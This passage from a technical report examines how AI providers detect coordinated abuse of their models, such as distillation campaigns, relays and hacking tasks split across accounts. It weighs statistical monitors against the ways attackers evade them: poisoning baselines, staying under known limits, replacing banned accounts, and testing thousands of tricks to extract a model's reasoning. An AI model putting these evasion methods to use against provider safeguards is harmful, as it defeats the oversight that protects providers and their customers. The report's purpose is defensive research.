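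It then compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the preceding four weeks. It subtracts the total expected for an account with the same number of ordinary requests, then divides by the usual spread, much as a CUSUM chart converts a daily count into standard deviations from the mean. After this adjustment, an account no longer looks unusual just because its requests cover a popular topic.

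This leaves a direction for each account that shows how its interests differ from everyone else's. The monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions, which is 1 if two accounts differ from the norm in the same way and near 0 if they have nothing in common. A cosine of 0.1 between two accounts means very little, but in a group of 50, each account has 49 such agreements, which add up to 4.9, while chance agreements largely cancel out. The monitor finds the accounts that agree most by calculating the leading eigenvector of the table of cosines, which gives each account a weight. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

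An earlier version also factored in how far each account was from the norm. An account that asked only about chemistry homework could easily skew the results, because it was very far from the norm even though it wasn't working with anyone. Khilar therefore removed each account's agreement with itself and gave all the directions equal length, a step called hollowing.

The monitor then scores the group by measuring how concentrated its requests are on a broad topic and how many are near-duplicates, both relative to chance, and taking the natural logarithm of the first measure divided by the second. A group that is 60 times as concentrated on a broad topic as chance would predict, but has only twice as many near-duplicates, would score ln(60/2), or about 3.4. Honest groups often score low because they share templates and so send nearly identical text.

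Finally, the monitor compares the score with those of whole past weeks. A common shortcut is to shuffle the data so that any remaining similarity between accounts is due to chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) does this to rank social media accounts. Shuffling is risky for setting an alarm limit because it also removes the similarity between honest accounts. In Khilar's simulation with strongly coordinated honest users, limits based on whole past weeks gave false alarms 0.6 percent of the time, while limits based on resampled individual accounts gave them 31 percent of the time for a group search and every time for a test of total traffic.

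Even a baseline built from real past weeks has to be recent. Khilar's fixed limits raised too many false alarms, partly because later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any baseline week.

### What the search caught

Higher criticism and single-account tests had caught almost none of Khilar's campaigns. The table shows how three versions of the group search did on the 17 later weeks. The basic version doesn't use hollowing, and the third scores several groups each week instead of one.

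| Traffic added to the week | Basic search | With hollowing | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Undisguised maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half ordinary requests | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' requests, with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest maths evaluation from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
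| Honest maths evaluation from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The group search did well on undisguised campaigns, but the only ones in the later weeks were about maths, which is probably close to the best case. In the development weeks, the basic search caught 93 percent of campaigns that sent generated maths problems, 62 percent of those that sent coding problems, and only 1 percent of those that used a broad set of instructions. A distiller who wants a general-purpose model may well send something closer to the broad set.

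The false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. In an earlier run on the development weeks, the hollowed search raised no false alarms in 960 harmless test windows. But those windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble each other. Using the same calculation as Wilks, 24 weeks without a false alarm give 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 12 percent. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the nominal rate.

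When the basic search raised a correct alarm on the development weeks, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged were colluding. But it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's 50 accounts, or roughly 6 to 16. Those accounts give an analyst a good place to start, but banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

The last two rows of the table represent a team that tests a model on a standard set of maths questions from several accounts, which is normal for a software company choosing a supplier. These rows are the most worrying for honest customers, because the basic search flagged such teams about as often as it flagged distillers. The anonymous company that said Anthropic had mistaken its automated tests for distillation described much the same situation. Evaluations on a broad range of subjects triggered the basic search in only 2 to 7 percent of weeks.

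The monitor caught questions written by people more often than generated ones (94 percent against 79 percent), although Khilar had expected it to recognise generated data. It detects groups of accounts that share an interest rare in ordinary traffic, whatever the reason for that interest. An alarm therefore justifies a review, which would have to establish who owns the accounts and what the owners do with the answers.

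Khilar also tested whether disguising a campaign makes it less valuable, by training a small language model on 3,000 requests and answers from each campaign. Before training, the model solved 3.5 percent of a set of school maths problems. Training on the undisguised campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, and training on the half-disguised one raised it by 7.6. The campaigns that escaped every version of the search raised it by at most 4.4 points.

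This is encouraging because an operator who hides well seems to lose more than half of the benefit. But a somewhat larger model that already had the skill gained about 10 points from just 100 requests, and disguise didn't measurably reduce that gain. The companies accused of large-scale distillation already have capable models, so they may be closer to the second case.

### When honest users look like a campaign

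Honest accounts can also coordinate, as the evaluation teams do, and so can hundreds of students with the same homework deadline. The monitor always finds some group that agrees more than the rest, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group. In one of Khilar's simulations with 100 accounts, a single tight group of ten honest accounts reduced detection from 100 percent to zero.

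A provider can measure this coordination by calculating the strength of the leading group in a real week, then again after shuffling the requests between accounts. In Khilar's development weeks, the real figure was 1.14 times the shuffled one, so honest accounts were hardly more coordinated than they would be by chance. In the later weeks, it was 2.22 times the shuffled one. The two periods came from the same service and were only months apart, so one measurement may not stay valid.

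The limit should also get stricter as the number of honest groups grows. If one such group appears each week and the provider accepts a false alarm in 1 percent of weeks, a campaign has to score higher than 99 percent of honest groups. With 100 groups a week, it has to score higher than all but about one in 10,000. In Khilar's data, however, the limit for the basic score changed little as the number of accounts grew. The calculation assumes that the groups are independent, which may not be true of real users.

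Some campaigns can't be separated from honest users even in principle. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of honest accounts sends requests in exactly the same pattern as the campaign. A test that catches the campaign with probability p also flags that honest group with probability p, so its false-alarm rate is at least πp. If the provider allows a false-alarm rate of at most α, p can be no higher than α/π.

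Comparing accounts can't separate a coordinated campaign from a legitimate group whose accounts look the same in the monitored data. If such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign in at most 10 percent of weeks. If a similar group appears every week, the limit falls to 1 percent. A better algorithm can't change this, so the provider has to find something else that differs between the two groups, such as how they pay.

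Relays come closest to this situation because they forward real people's requests, whose topics need not look unusual. Their volume need not look unusual either, since accounts in the Moonshot relay averaged about 39 requests a week, similar to the accounts in Khilar's tests. Khilar's experiments showed that operators have trouble inventing requests that are both useful and natural, but a relay doesn't have to invent any.

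A relay account may still stand out because it covers an improbable range of interests, as with the account Anthropic found, or because its topics change more abruptly than one person's would. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

### Small campaigns among many accounts

In nearly all of Khilar's tests, colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in the window. Colluding accounts make up a far smaller share in practice. If a provider had a million active accounts, the 5,380 accounts in the Moonshot relay would be about 0.5 percent of them.

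To approach those shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks while keeping the campaign at 50 accounts. The table shows results for the basic search, with limits chosen in hindsight to give false alarms 1 percent of the time, which a provider could not do in practice.

| Accounts in total | Colluding share | Campaigns the search caught | Campaigns whose true members scored above the limit |
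|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the monitor would have raised the alarm every time if it had been given the right 50 accounts to score. The search failed because it selected other accounts. With hollowing, the colluding accounts were still easy to distinguish from random noise, but three other groups among the 10,000 accounts ranked ahead of them.

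Scoring several groups each week largely solves this, again with limits set in hindsight. This method found 93 to 100 percent of undisguised campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. When Khilar set the limits in a way a provider could, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Khilar concludes that no detector was both accurate and sensitive enough when colluding accounts made up 2.5 percent of the population or less.

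A false alarm in 5 percent of weeks may be acceptable, though, since that is only two or three a year. Each flags a group of accounts, but the budget for single-account charts allowed 50 false alarms a day. The bigger concerns are that only 54 to 73 percent of the accounts flagged in these tests were colluding, and that pooling accounts from different weeks removes most benign coordination, so real weeks with this many accounts would probably be harder.

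A provider can't avoid the problem by randomly dividing its accounts into small windows, because that also divides the campaign. When each window contained one colluding account, all of Khilar's detectors failed in all 352 tests.

### Collecting suspicious requests across accounts

Khilar's monitor checks for a shared interest but not for whether any request is harmful. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) combines both checks. It covers hacking tasks that an operator divides among accounts so that each piece looks like ordinary engineering work. Divided tasks are hard to judge even within a single conversation. Pramod and colleagues found that every monitor they tested was poor at locating where the harm began.

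In Brown and colleagues' system, a standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then embeds the conversation and assigns it to the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Comparing a request with a few cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

The system keeps the most suspicious conversations from each cluster. When their combined scores exceed a limit, or when a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the evidence from several accounts together and decides whether to allow the request. The system adds up weak evidence across accounts that seem to be doing related work, whereas a CUSUM chart adds it up over time for one series. This review is rare, so about 99 percent of requests are barely delayed.

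Brown and colleagues hid 50 divided attacks in a simulated stream of harmless conversations, mostly from coding and web-browsing agents. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their system caught 65.8 percent of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55 percent at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The difference is about five attacks in 50, but they repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic.

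With only 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks at rates between 2.35 and 3.09 percent, while the standard monitor caught 75 percent at 2.72 percent. Brown and colleagues report that their system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. This is a serious limitation for a provider whose harmless conversations may outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to 1.

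An attack counts as caught if the system refuses any one of the attack's harmful requests, so catching it may not stop it. The operator may already have most of the answers by then, or may retry the refused request from another account. On average, though, the system caught attacks about 30 percent earlier than the standard monitor did.

A rate of 1.47 percent is too high for most uses. Of a million harmless conversations, 14,700 would include a wrongful refusal, about 15 times as many as at 0.1 percent, the upper bound Anthropic gives for its distillation classifier. Even in the simulation, the system interrupted about 1.5 harmless conversations for every harmful one present, so at least 60 percent of the conversations it interrupted were harmless. If only one in 10,000 conversations were harmful, more than 99 percent of those interrupted would be harmless.

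The design could still be useful if the provider replaced the refusal with a milder response, such as sending flagged clusters to an analyst in order of severity, as it would with any other alarm. Clustering would save the analyst some work because related conversations from different accounts would arrive together.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system, knowing fully how it worked. They found that rewording could scatter related requests over several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The exercise also showed that the system catches people who repeatedly try to talk a model out of its safety rules, because they reuse variants of the same text when they switch accounts.

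Clustering by topic has the same basic weakness as Khilar's monitor, because honest users may ask for the same things. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies for this situation, and each either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

Comparing accounts works much better when the provider already knows some of the campaign's members, perhaps from a shared payment card. Khilar gave the hollowed search 30 percent of a campaign's accounts and had it add the 50 accounts whose interests agreed most with theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 percent of the colluding accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Only 35 colluding accounts were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were honest, and someone would still have to check the list.

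Investigators can also use timing to extend a list of known accounts without reading any requests. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) relies on the fact that a campaign's software usually has a fixed number of workers, programs that send a request, wait for the answer and then send the next one. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once. The accounts take turns, whereas SynchroTrap looks for accounts that act at the same time.

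When accounts take turns, the number busy at any moment varies less than it would if they were unrelated. Suppose each of the 40 accounts is busy a fifth of the time. Each account then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts belonged to unrelated people, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of 6.4, so it would typically be about 2.5 above or below its average of eight. If eight workers were always active, the number would stay at eight and its variance would be zero. The ratio of the actual variance to the sum of the separate variances is therefore near 1 for unrelated accounts and below 1 for accounts that take turns. Shared influences, such as a popular news event, push it above 1.

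Khilar tested several statistics of this kind on a live system with 742 accounts and on records from a commercial hosting service with up to 3,069. When 20 percent of a group was already known, timing separated the remaining members from honest accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. At 0.92, the average colluding account would still rank below about 8 percent of honest ones, or about 240 out of 3,000. Timing is therefore more useful for narrowing a search than for deciding whom to ban.

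The commercial records also contained two groups of accounts, one of 46 and one of 56, with almost identical request counts, which Khilar identified as real relays. Khilar also planted groups in these records, but an attempt to find them without starting from any known accounts failed.

One of the test groups was a legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys, and its timing looked just like a campaign's. An analyst could probably clear a company like this quickly, because all its keys would be registered to the same customer. Accounts that take turns but are registered to dozens of apparently unrelated people are much harder to explain.

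## Do the limits hold when attackers respond to them?

Control charts come from factories, where a worn cutting tool keeps making parts that are slightly too thick wherever the engineers set the limit. But the operator of an abuse campaign can find out what raises an alarm and then change what the accounts do.

There is good evidence that operators test defences and adapt to them. Anthropic described one AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the few tricks that worked in a larger attack. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognised it. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks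 one, and check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

Attackers who respond to the limits mostly affect the detection delays calculated earlier. Those delays assume that a campaign starts suddenly, stays the same size and keeps the same accounts, and an attacker can avoid all three. The false-alarm rate depends on honest customers, who have little reason to study the limits.

### Abuse that is already in the baseline

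A baseline describes normal usage only if it contains little abuse, and a provider can't be sure of that. In the earlier illustration, 60 baseline days averaged about 12,000 sign-ups a day with a standard deviation of 500, which gave an upper limit of 13,500. If an operator had opened 3,000 extra accounts on 12 of those days, the mean would have been 12,600 and the standard deviation 1,300, raising the limit to 16,500. Another day with 3,000 extra sign-ups would then total about 15,000 and almost certainly raise no alarm.

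Robust estimation reduces this problem by using the median instead of the mean. To estimate the spread, the provider takes each day's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances and multiplies it by about 1.49, which gives the standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. Twelve bad days out of 60 change either figure only modestly. The limit would be about 14,200, and the chart would catch roughly 94 percent of days with 3,000 extra sign-ups.

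However, on clean data that follow a bell curve, this estimate of the spread needs about 2.7 times as many days to be equally accurate. Days of high legitimate use also barely affect it, so the limit will be too low for a service that has many of them.

Robust estimation doesn't help if the operator opened 3,000 accounts on all 60 days. The centre line would then be 15,000, and the campaign would look normal on the chart. The alarm would go off only when the operator stopped and sign-ups fell to six standard deviations below the centre. An unexplained drop is therefore worth investigating, since it may be the end of an undetected campaign.

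A provider can also build the baseline from customers whose identity it has verified. But most of these customers are probably businesses, and a limit that suits them would be too loose for personal accounts. A verified account can still belong to a relay or be used by someone who stole its key.

### Limits that learn to accept a campaign

A campaign can grow slowly enough for a moving baseline to absorb it. When an attacker does this on purpose, security researchers call it boiling the frog. It is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a detector learns from.

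In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured how a simulated attacker affected a detector for backbone networks, the main long-distance links of the internet. The detector learned from a week of traffic how volumes on different links normally rise and fall together, and flagged departures from that pattern. The attacker planned to send a flood through the network later, so it first added harmless extra traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to expect large swings there.

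When the attacker spent one week preparing, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10 percent, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from 3.67 percent to 28 percent. Preparing over several weeks was more effective. When the attacker increased traffic on those links by 5 percent a week and the detector retrained weekly, half of the floods escaped after three weeks. At 15 percent a week, more than 70 percent escaped. Before each retraining, the detector discarded everything it had flagged, but on the slower schedules this removed only about 5 percent of the added traffic.

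These multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term trend, which is a serious limitation of the experiment. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic, but it changed too much for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attacker. On real traffic, a detector can't easily distinguish poisoning from legitimate changes.

Khilar ran a similar experiment on chat logs, in which a campaign grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test. The table shows how often each version of the group search caught the campaign once it reached full size.

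| Version of the search | Campaign starts at full size | Campaign grows over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| With hollowing | 98% | 32% |
| Several groups | 89% | 0% |
| Basic, limits from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Basic, limits from the previous eight weeks | 79% | 32% |

The growing campaign corrupted both the sample of ordinary requests that the monitor compared accounts with and the past scores that set the limit. Diluting the contaminated scores takes a long history. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the limit is the score that only 1 percent of past weeks exceeded, so the contaminated weeks determine the limit once they make up more than 1 percent of the history. To keep eight contaminated weeks below that share, a provider would need more than 15 years of data.

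A campaign that grows in equal steps over eight weeks sends only about half as many requests in that time as one that starts at full size. The delay may matter more than the lost requests to a distiller who wants a new model's outputs before competitors get them. A relay loses nothing by growing slowly, because its customers would probably arrive gradually anyway.

Poisoning works better in some settings than in others. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors in industrial control systems were more robust to it. One plausible reason is that physical laws link the measurements in a plant, so a false reading has to agree with many others. API customers' requests are not linked by such laws.

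One defence against gradual growth is to keep a frozen copy of an early baseline beside the moving one. In an earlier run of Khilar's experiment, gradual growth cut detection by the basic search from 95 to 12 percent, and adding a frozen reference raised it to 44 percent. But false alarms rose to 5.2 percent of harmless weeks, against a target of 1 percent, because honest usage had also moved away from the frozen copy. Khilar also tried raising an alarm when the frozen and moving comparisons diverged, but this caught only 3 percent of the growing campaigns.

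Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their detector with robust estimates of the centre, the spread and the alarm limit. The new version was much harder to poison and lost very little accuracy when nobody was attacking. However, robust methods need most of the data to be legitimate, and a campaign present in every recent week no longer looks like an outlier.

A provider can also restrict how far its limits move. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studied a detector that keeps updating the centre of its normal data. Poisoning worked well against the detector without constraints, but constraints such as a maximum false-positive rate could make it arbitrarily difficult. This is probably because moving the centre away from honest traffic causes that traffic to trigger alarms, which exposes the attack.

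Poisoning has the opposite effect on an upper limit on usage, raising the limit and making false alarms rarer. The provider should therefore investigate a fall in the number of alarms. If usage followed a bell curve, a shared limit that was only 0.2 standard deviations too high would reduce the 50 false alarms a day budgeted earlier to about 20. This check works for limits that many accounts share, but it would miss colluding accounts that had each raised only their own limit.

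Khilar recommends auditing how the limits drift, and a provider could require a person to approve any unusually large rise in them. How much abuse could still get through depends on how fast legitimate traffic grows. Suppose legitimate traffic is 100 million requests a day and grows by 13.4 percent a month, the monthly equivalent of the earlier 4.6-fold annual rate. If the provider automatically approves monthly rises of up to 15 percent, a campaign could still reach about 1.6 million requests a day within a month, the average Anthropic alleged Alibaba sent. A tighter rule would catch more abuse, but staff would have to review legitimate growth almost every month.

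### Staying below a known limit

Once operators know a limit, they can spread their requests across enough accounts to stay under it. With the earlier limit of 569 requests per account per day, an operator who wanted 3 million requests a day could avoid every alarm by using about 5,300 accounts, compared with the 3,500 or more that Alibaba allegedly used at its peak. The limit is still useful because the operator has to obtain and maintain about 1,800 more accounts, each with a payment method and a chance of exposing the others. At a limit of 50 requests a day, the operator would need 60,000 accounts.

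Keeping the limit secret helps only until attackers work it out. They learn immediately that they have crossed it if they are blocked, as the 12,000 test requests illustrate, but if the alarm sends the account to an analyst, they learn nothing until somebody acts. A provider can therefore keep its review limits hidden for much longer than its blocking limits.

The provider can also vary the limits. Ali, Ashfaq and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a science of anomaly detection system evasion*, proposed randomising a detector's settings with a secret key, because attackers can estimate fixed ones. Suppose the provider sets a new limit for each account every day, drawn uniformly at random between 400 and 700 requests. An account that sends 560 a day, which is under the fixed limit, would have a 53 percent chance of raising an alarm each day. To cut that chance to 5 percent, the account could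 send no more than 415 a day, and the operator would need about 7,200 accounts.

Random limits also burden honest customers. In the lognormal illustration, false alarms would rise from about 3,500 to 4,000 a day per million accounts. Over a few weeks, most of the 7,000 customers who regularly send more than 400 requests would trigger an alarm. Those customers would have trouble contesting a restriction, since the provider couldn't tell them which limit to stay under. Random limits seem reasonable for deciding whom to review, but hard to defend as the sole reason for a ban.

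### New accounts after a ban

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic also banned the platform for life scientists that had hidden its users' requests. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

Each replacement also discards evidence. If a CUSUM chart has been adding up an account's small deviations for ten days, a ban ends that total and the replacement account starts at zero. An alarm may also catch only expendable accounts. In one of Khilar's tests, five accounts sent the campaign's most conspicuous requests, and the basic search flagged those five and none of the other 45. The hollowed search still flagged about half of the others.

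Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so it can act against the whole operation. This seems the right response to attackers who replace banned accounts, but the abuse continues during the investigation. At the alleged peak of the Alibaba campaign, each extra day would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges.

Identity checks make new accounts harder for attackers to get. Anthropic can require a check when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Some honest customers will refuse or be unable to comply. If 12,000 people signed up each day and 1 percent dropped out at a compulsory check, the provider would lose 120 customers a day. Checking only suspicious accounts would lose far fewer customers, but it relies on the alarm to identify those accounts.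 Neither policy stops somebody who uses a stolen key, because the account's real owner has already passed the check.

An operator can also switch to another model or provider. Anthropic reported that Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded the attack. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those safeguards weaker. NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers spread their work over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access compare what they see.

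Sharing alarms among providers could reveal a campaign that is small at each one. It could also lead all of them to block an innocent customer because of one provider's mistake. Two alarms with the same cause are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, a software company that runs one set of test questions on models from three providers may look to all three as if it is distilling their models. Providers can limit the harm by sharing the evidence behind an alarm, such as a repeated prompt or a payment pattern, and having each recipient investigate before it acts.

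### Throttling at random

All these defences still depend on past traffic, but Khilar proposes a test that doesn't. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether work moves to a second group. If the second group becomes busier whenever the first is slowed, the two are probably connected.

In Khilar's simulation, a random draw decided which of 12 weeks would be slow, with at least one week of each kind, which allows 4,094 schedules. The monitor measured how much more of the suspected kind of work the second group did during the slow weeks, or the weeks just after them, than at other times. It then calculated what that difference would have been under each of the other schedules. The p-value is the share of all schedules that give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

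The test remains valid however much ordinary traffic grows, drifts or jumps. If the groups are unconnected, a holiday or a model launch would have changed the second group's usage in the same week whatever schedule the provider drew, and the random draw doesn't depend on such events. An operator can't bias the comparison in advance, because the provider makes the draw afterwards. In 120 simulated runs with no connection between the groups, the test raised one false alarm at the 1 percent level, about as many as expected.

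When the flagged group held about half of a campaign's accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to its unflagged accounts. Campaigns that dropped the work instead lost 40 percent of their output, which is also a good result for the provider. At 10,000 accounts, the flagged group contained the entire campaign, so the campaign had no unflagged accounts to move work to and the test had no shift to detect.

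Honest teams are a bigger problem. A team of 20 accounts that shared a work queue set off the test in 82 to 98 percent of runs when half of its accounts were flagged. The test correctly detects that such accounts are connected, but many businesses connect their accounts so that work continues when one fails. Khilar estimates that the provider would also slow down 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it found.

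The test takes twelve weeks, which is far too long for a ten-day operation. A provider could try daily periods, which would shorten it to twelve days, but Khilar simulated only weekly ones. The test would also miss work that moved to another company's model. It is probably most useful against a long-running relay, when the provider already suspects two groups of accounts but has found no shared payment card or network address.

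### Testing limits before relying on them

A provider can first replay old traffic. For each past week, it calculates the limits only from earlier weeks and counts the alarms. As in Khilar's study, it should replay whole weeks instead of shuffled data. Analysts then have to check the alarms, since some may have been caused by campaigns that nobody noticed at the time.

Replay works well for measuring the daily workload from a million accounts, but much less well for a chart that produces one result a week. By Wilks's reasoning, the provider would need 299 harmless weeks without an alarm, or almost six years, to be 95 percent confident that the weekly false-alarm rate is below 1 percent.

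The provider can measure detection by inserting an artificial campaign into the same weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues did this with floods, adding one to each of 144 routes at each of 2,016 points in a week. In the final evaluation, Khilar scored every week with and without the campaign, and counted a detection only if the alarm went off with the campaign but not without it. Without this rule, a detector that raised alarms constantly would appear to catch everything.

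The artificial campaigns must be realistically small, and most of Khilar's were too large. A provider should test a range of sizes, down to perhaps 50 accounts in 100,000, and include campaigns that grow slowly or replace their accounts. It should also insert traffic from honest evaluation teams to measure how often the alarm wrongly flags them as distillers.

Artificial accounts can be easy to spot because of how they were built rather than because of the abuse in them. Khilar assembled some from requests by many different people, which made them less focused than any real user. Even accounts filled with random genuine requests ranked above harmless traffic with an AUC of 0.88. Providers can avoid this problem by replaying the logs of campaigns they have banned, but those logs cover only the campaigns that were detected. Replayed attacks also don't react to the limits, so it is worth paying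 a team to try to defeat the limits, as Brown and colleagues did.

The last step is to freeze every setting and run the system once on data that wasn't used to design it, because detection rates from development may not carry over to new data. When half of a campaign's requests were ordinary ones, Khilar's basic search caught it 21 percent of the time during development but never in the final evaluation, which used 17 later weeks of data. The version that scored several groups fell from around 40 percent to zero, while the hollowed search held up. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 74 of the 184 were wrong. A provider that adjusts its limits after seeing the final results needs new data for the next evaluation.

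### The case against anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors after many years of research. They blamed the serious consequences of errors, the shortage of good training data and the enormous variety of ordinary traffic. They added that such detectors are very hard to evaluate, and that an analyst can tell from an alarm that something is unusual but not what it means. They also argued that machine learning is much better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new.

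Most of this applies to API abuse. Khilar's monitor, for example, can't distinguish honest evaluation teams from distillers. But evasion is a bigger concern here than Sommer and Paxson's paper suggests. They gave it less weight in many environments because most attackers at the time went after whatever was easiest to break into. Distillers want the outputs of a few particular models, and have good reason to study the defences of the companies that sell them.

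Providers can train classifiers on campaigns they have already caught, a task that Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning did well. Anthropic has built classifiers for extraction attempts. But an operator who tries 12,000 variations is looking for one unlike those the classifier was trained on, so an alarm that doesn't depend on recognising the method is still useful.

The more convincing reply is that narrow detectors have worked against people who adapt. SynchroTrap, which looked only for synchronised actions, found more than two million malicious accounts in a month on Facebook and Instagram. This fits Sommer and Paxson's own advice to choose a specific threat and understand why the detector should be able to detect it. A chart of requests that paste encrypted reasoning into a new conversation follows that advice. If an alarm instead covers any account that looks unusual in any of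 fifty ways, the analyst must first work out what each alert might mean.
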